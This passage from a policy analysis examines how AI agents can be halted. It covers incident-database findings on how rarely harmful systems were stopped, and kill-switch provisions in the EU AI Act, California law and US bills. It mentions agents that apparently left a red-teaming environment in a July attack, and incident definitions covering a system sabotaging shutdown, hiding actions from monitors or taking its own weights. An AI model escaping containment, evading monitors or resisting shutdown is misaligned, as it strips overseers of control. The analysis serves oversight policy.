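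The 80% figure doesn't measure how well late stops work. Perez didn't count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop, so the 972 cases include sudden accidents, such as a fatal car crash, that no late stop could have made less serious. His main questions covered whether a stop occurred and what made it possible, but not how long it took or how much harm it averted.

The database is also a collection of failures. If an operator halts an agent before it does damage, the public may never hear of it, so the true share of stops is probably higher than 20%. But Perez calculates that the no-stop share would rise to about 86% if he resolved the disputed cases the other way. Neither figure applies to AI systems in general, because the database overrepresents recent and visible harms such as deepfakes.

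The classifications vary in reliability. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. They also agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it, which weakens the comparison in the table. Perez checked 24 difficult cases in which the models had agreed and changed the classification in five. He also made it a rule to classify most harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, which accounts for much of why missing legal authority appears so often.

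### What stop laws require

Rules that require a stop are almost as rare. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven that contain a binding requirement to stop a system or make stopping possible. They are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's law on AI. Only the EU act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean laws deal with halting a running system. The other four provide for suspending a service or withdrawing permission to use it. Perez doesn't claim his list is complete, and he leaves out laws on particular activities, such as vehicle codes.

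A law requiring that AI agents can be stopped would help against a hostile agent mainly if it also limited how long stopping could take, restricted what the agent could do before then, or required someone to undo the damage afterward. Existing rules do little of this.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to let their human overseers interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must halt in a safe state, but the article sets no time limit for halting and doesn't require anyone to reverse what the system did beforehand. An accompanying non-binding recital comes closer to restricting the agent in advance, because it calls for built-in constraints that the system can't override.

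The article's duties haven't yet taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment moved the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Elsewhere, the Act does set a deadline for operators whose systems break the rules. Authorities can give them up to 15 working days, or three weeks, to correct or withdraw the system. That may suit a faulty product, but it is about four times as long as the July attack on Hugging Face, counted from the agents' return to the internet.

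California's law also requires a company that licenses its AI system to others to revoke a license within 96 hours if the licensee has altered the system so that it can't label its output as AI-generated. A connection running at one gigabit per second can send about 43 terabytes in that time. The law is about labels, so the comparison shows only that ordinary legal deadlines are much longer than the times that matter for stopping an agent.

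In the United States, the most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. It would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. If the Department of Homeland Security determined that a serious incident had occurred, it could order a developer to use these powers. The developer would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order.

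The bill sets no deadline for the halt and requires only that the developer do these things "as soon as practicable". The department would first have to reach its decision and consult the Department of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A developer would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Even if every official acted promptly, an order would probably come too late to stop a decisive step that takes only hours.

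The bill's definition of an incident suits hostile agents better than its deadlines do. Besides deaths and financial losses, it covers a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. An order could therefore come after a decisive step but before most of the harm that step makes possible. That would be the more useful kind of late stop, as long as no copy of the system has escaped.

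One provision could limit an agent in advance. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider, but not necessarily adopt, a requirement that developers be able to slow a system down, reduce its computing power or disable some of its abilities when there is evidence of a credible risk. The bill does not require anyone to repair the damage, although preserving the weights and records would help investigators find out what needs repairing.

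The July attack might not have counted as an incident under the bill, whose definition excludes structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. A law written in response to an attack shouldn't leave room for that dispute. In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

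Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he tried to pass it by unanimous consent in September, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul wanted Congress to study the technology first and worried that the mandate could apply to search engines and medical software. Under the bill, the companies would decide when to use the switch. This avoids waiting for a government order but relies on the people who let the June 27 run continue, or others like them.

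Two other proposals are less directly about switches but could do more before an agent acts. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", without waiting for harm to occur. The planned Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency develop guidelines for finding agents, monitoring them and deciding which uses to accept. An organization that doesn't know which agents it is running can't limit what they do, so an inventory is a sensible first step.

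Scientists and companies have also tried to agree on good practice. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues), a report with more than 100 contributors, lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents. These include interruptibility and least privilege, the long-standing security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. Least privilege bears more directly on the speed condition, because an agent without permission to delete backups must first obtain it, which takes time and may raise an alarm. The report is a scientific consensus, not a policy document, so it can't impose a deadline on anyone.

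Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every place where someone could halt it, emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on, and safeguards for when the stop fails. A regulator could add a requirement that the stop be faster than any decisive step the agent could take. Operators would list the decisive steps open to their agents, estimate the shortest time each would take, and run unannounced drills to measure how long detection and halting take. If a step is faster than the stop, they would have to slow it down, make it reversible or remove the access it needs. The list would never be complete, but people outside the company could check the times measured in each drill.
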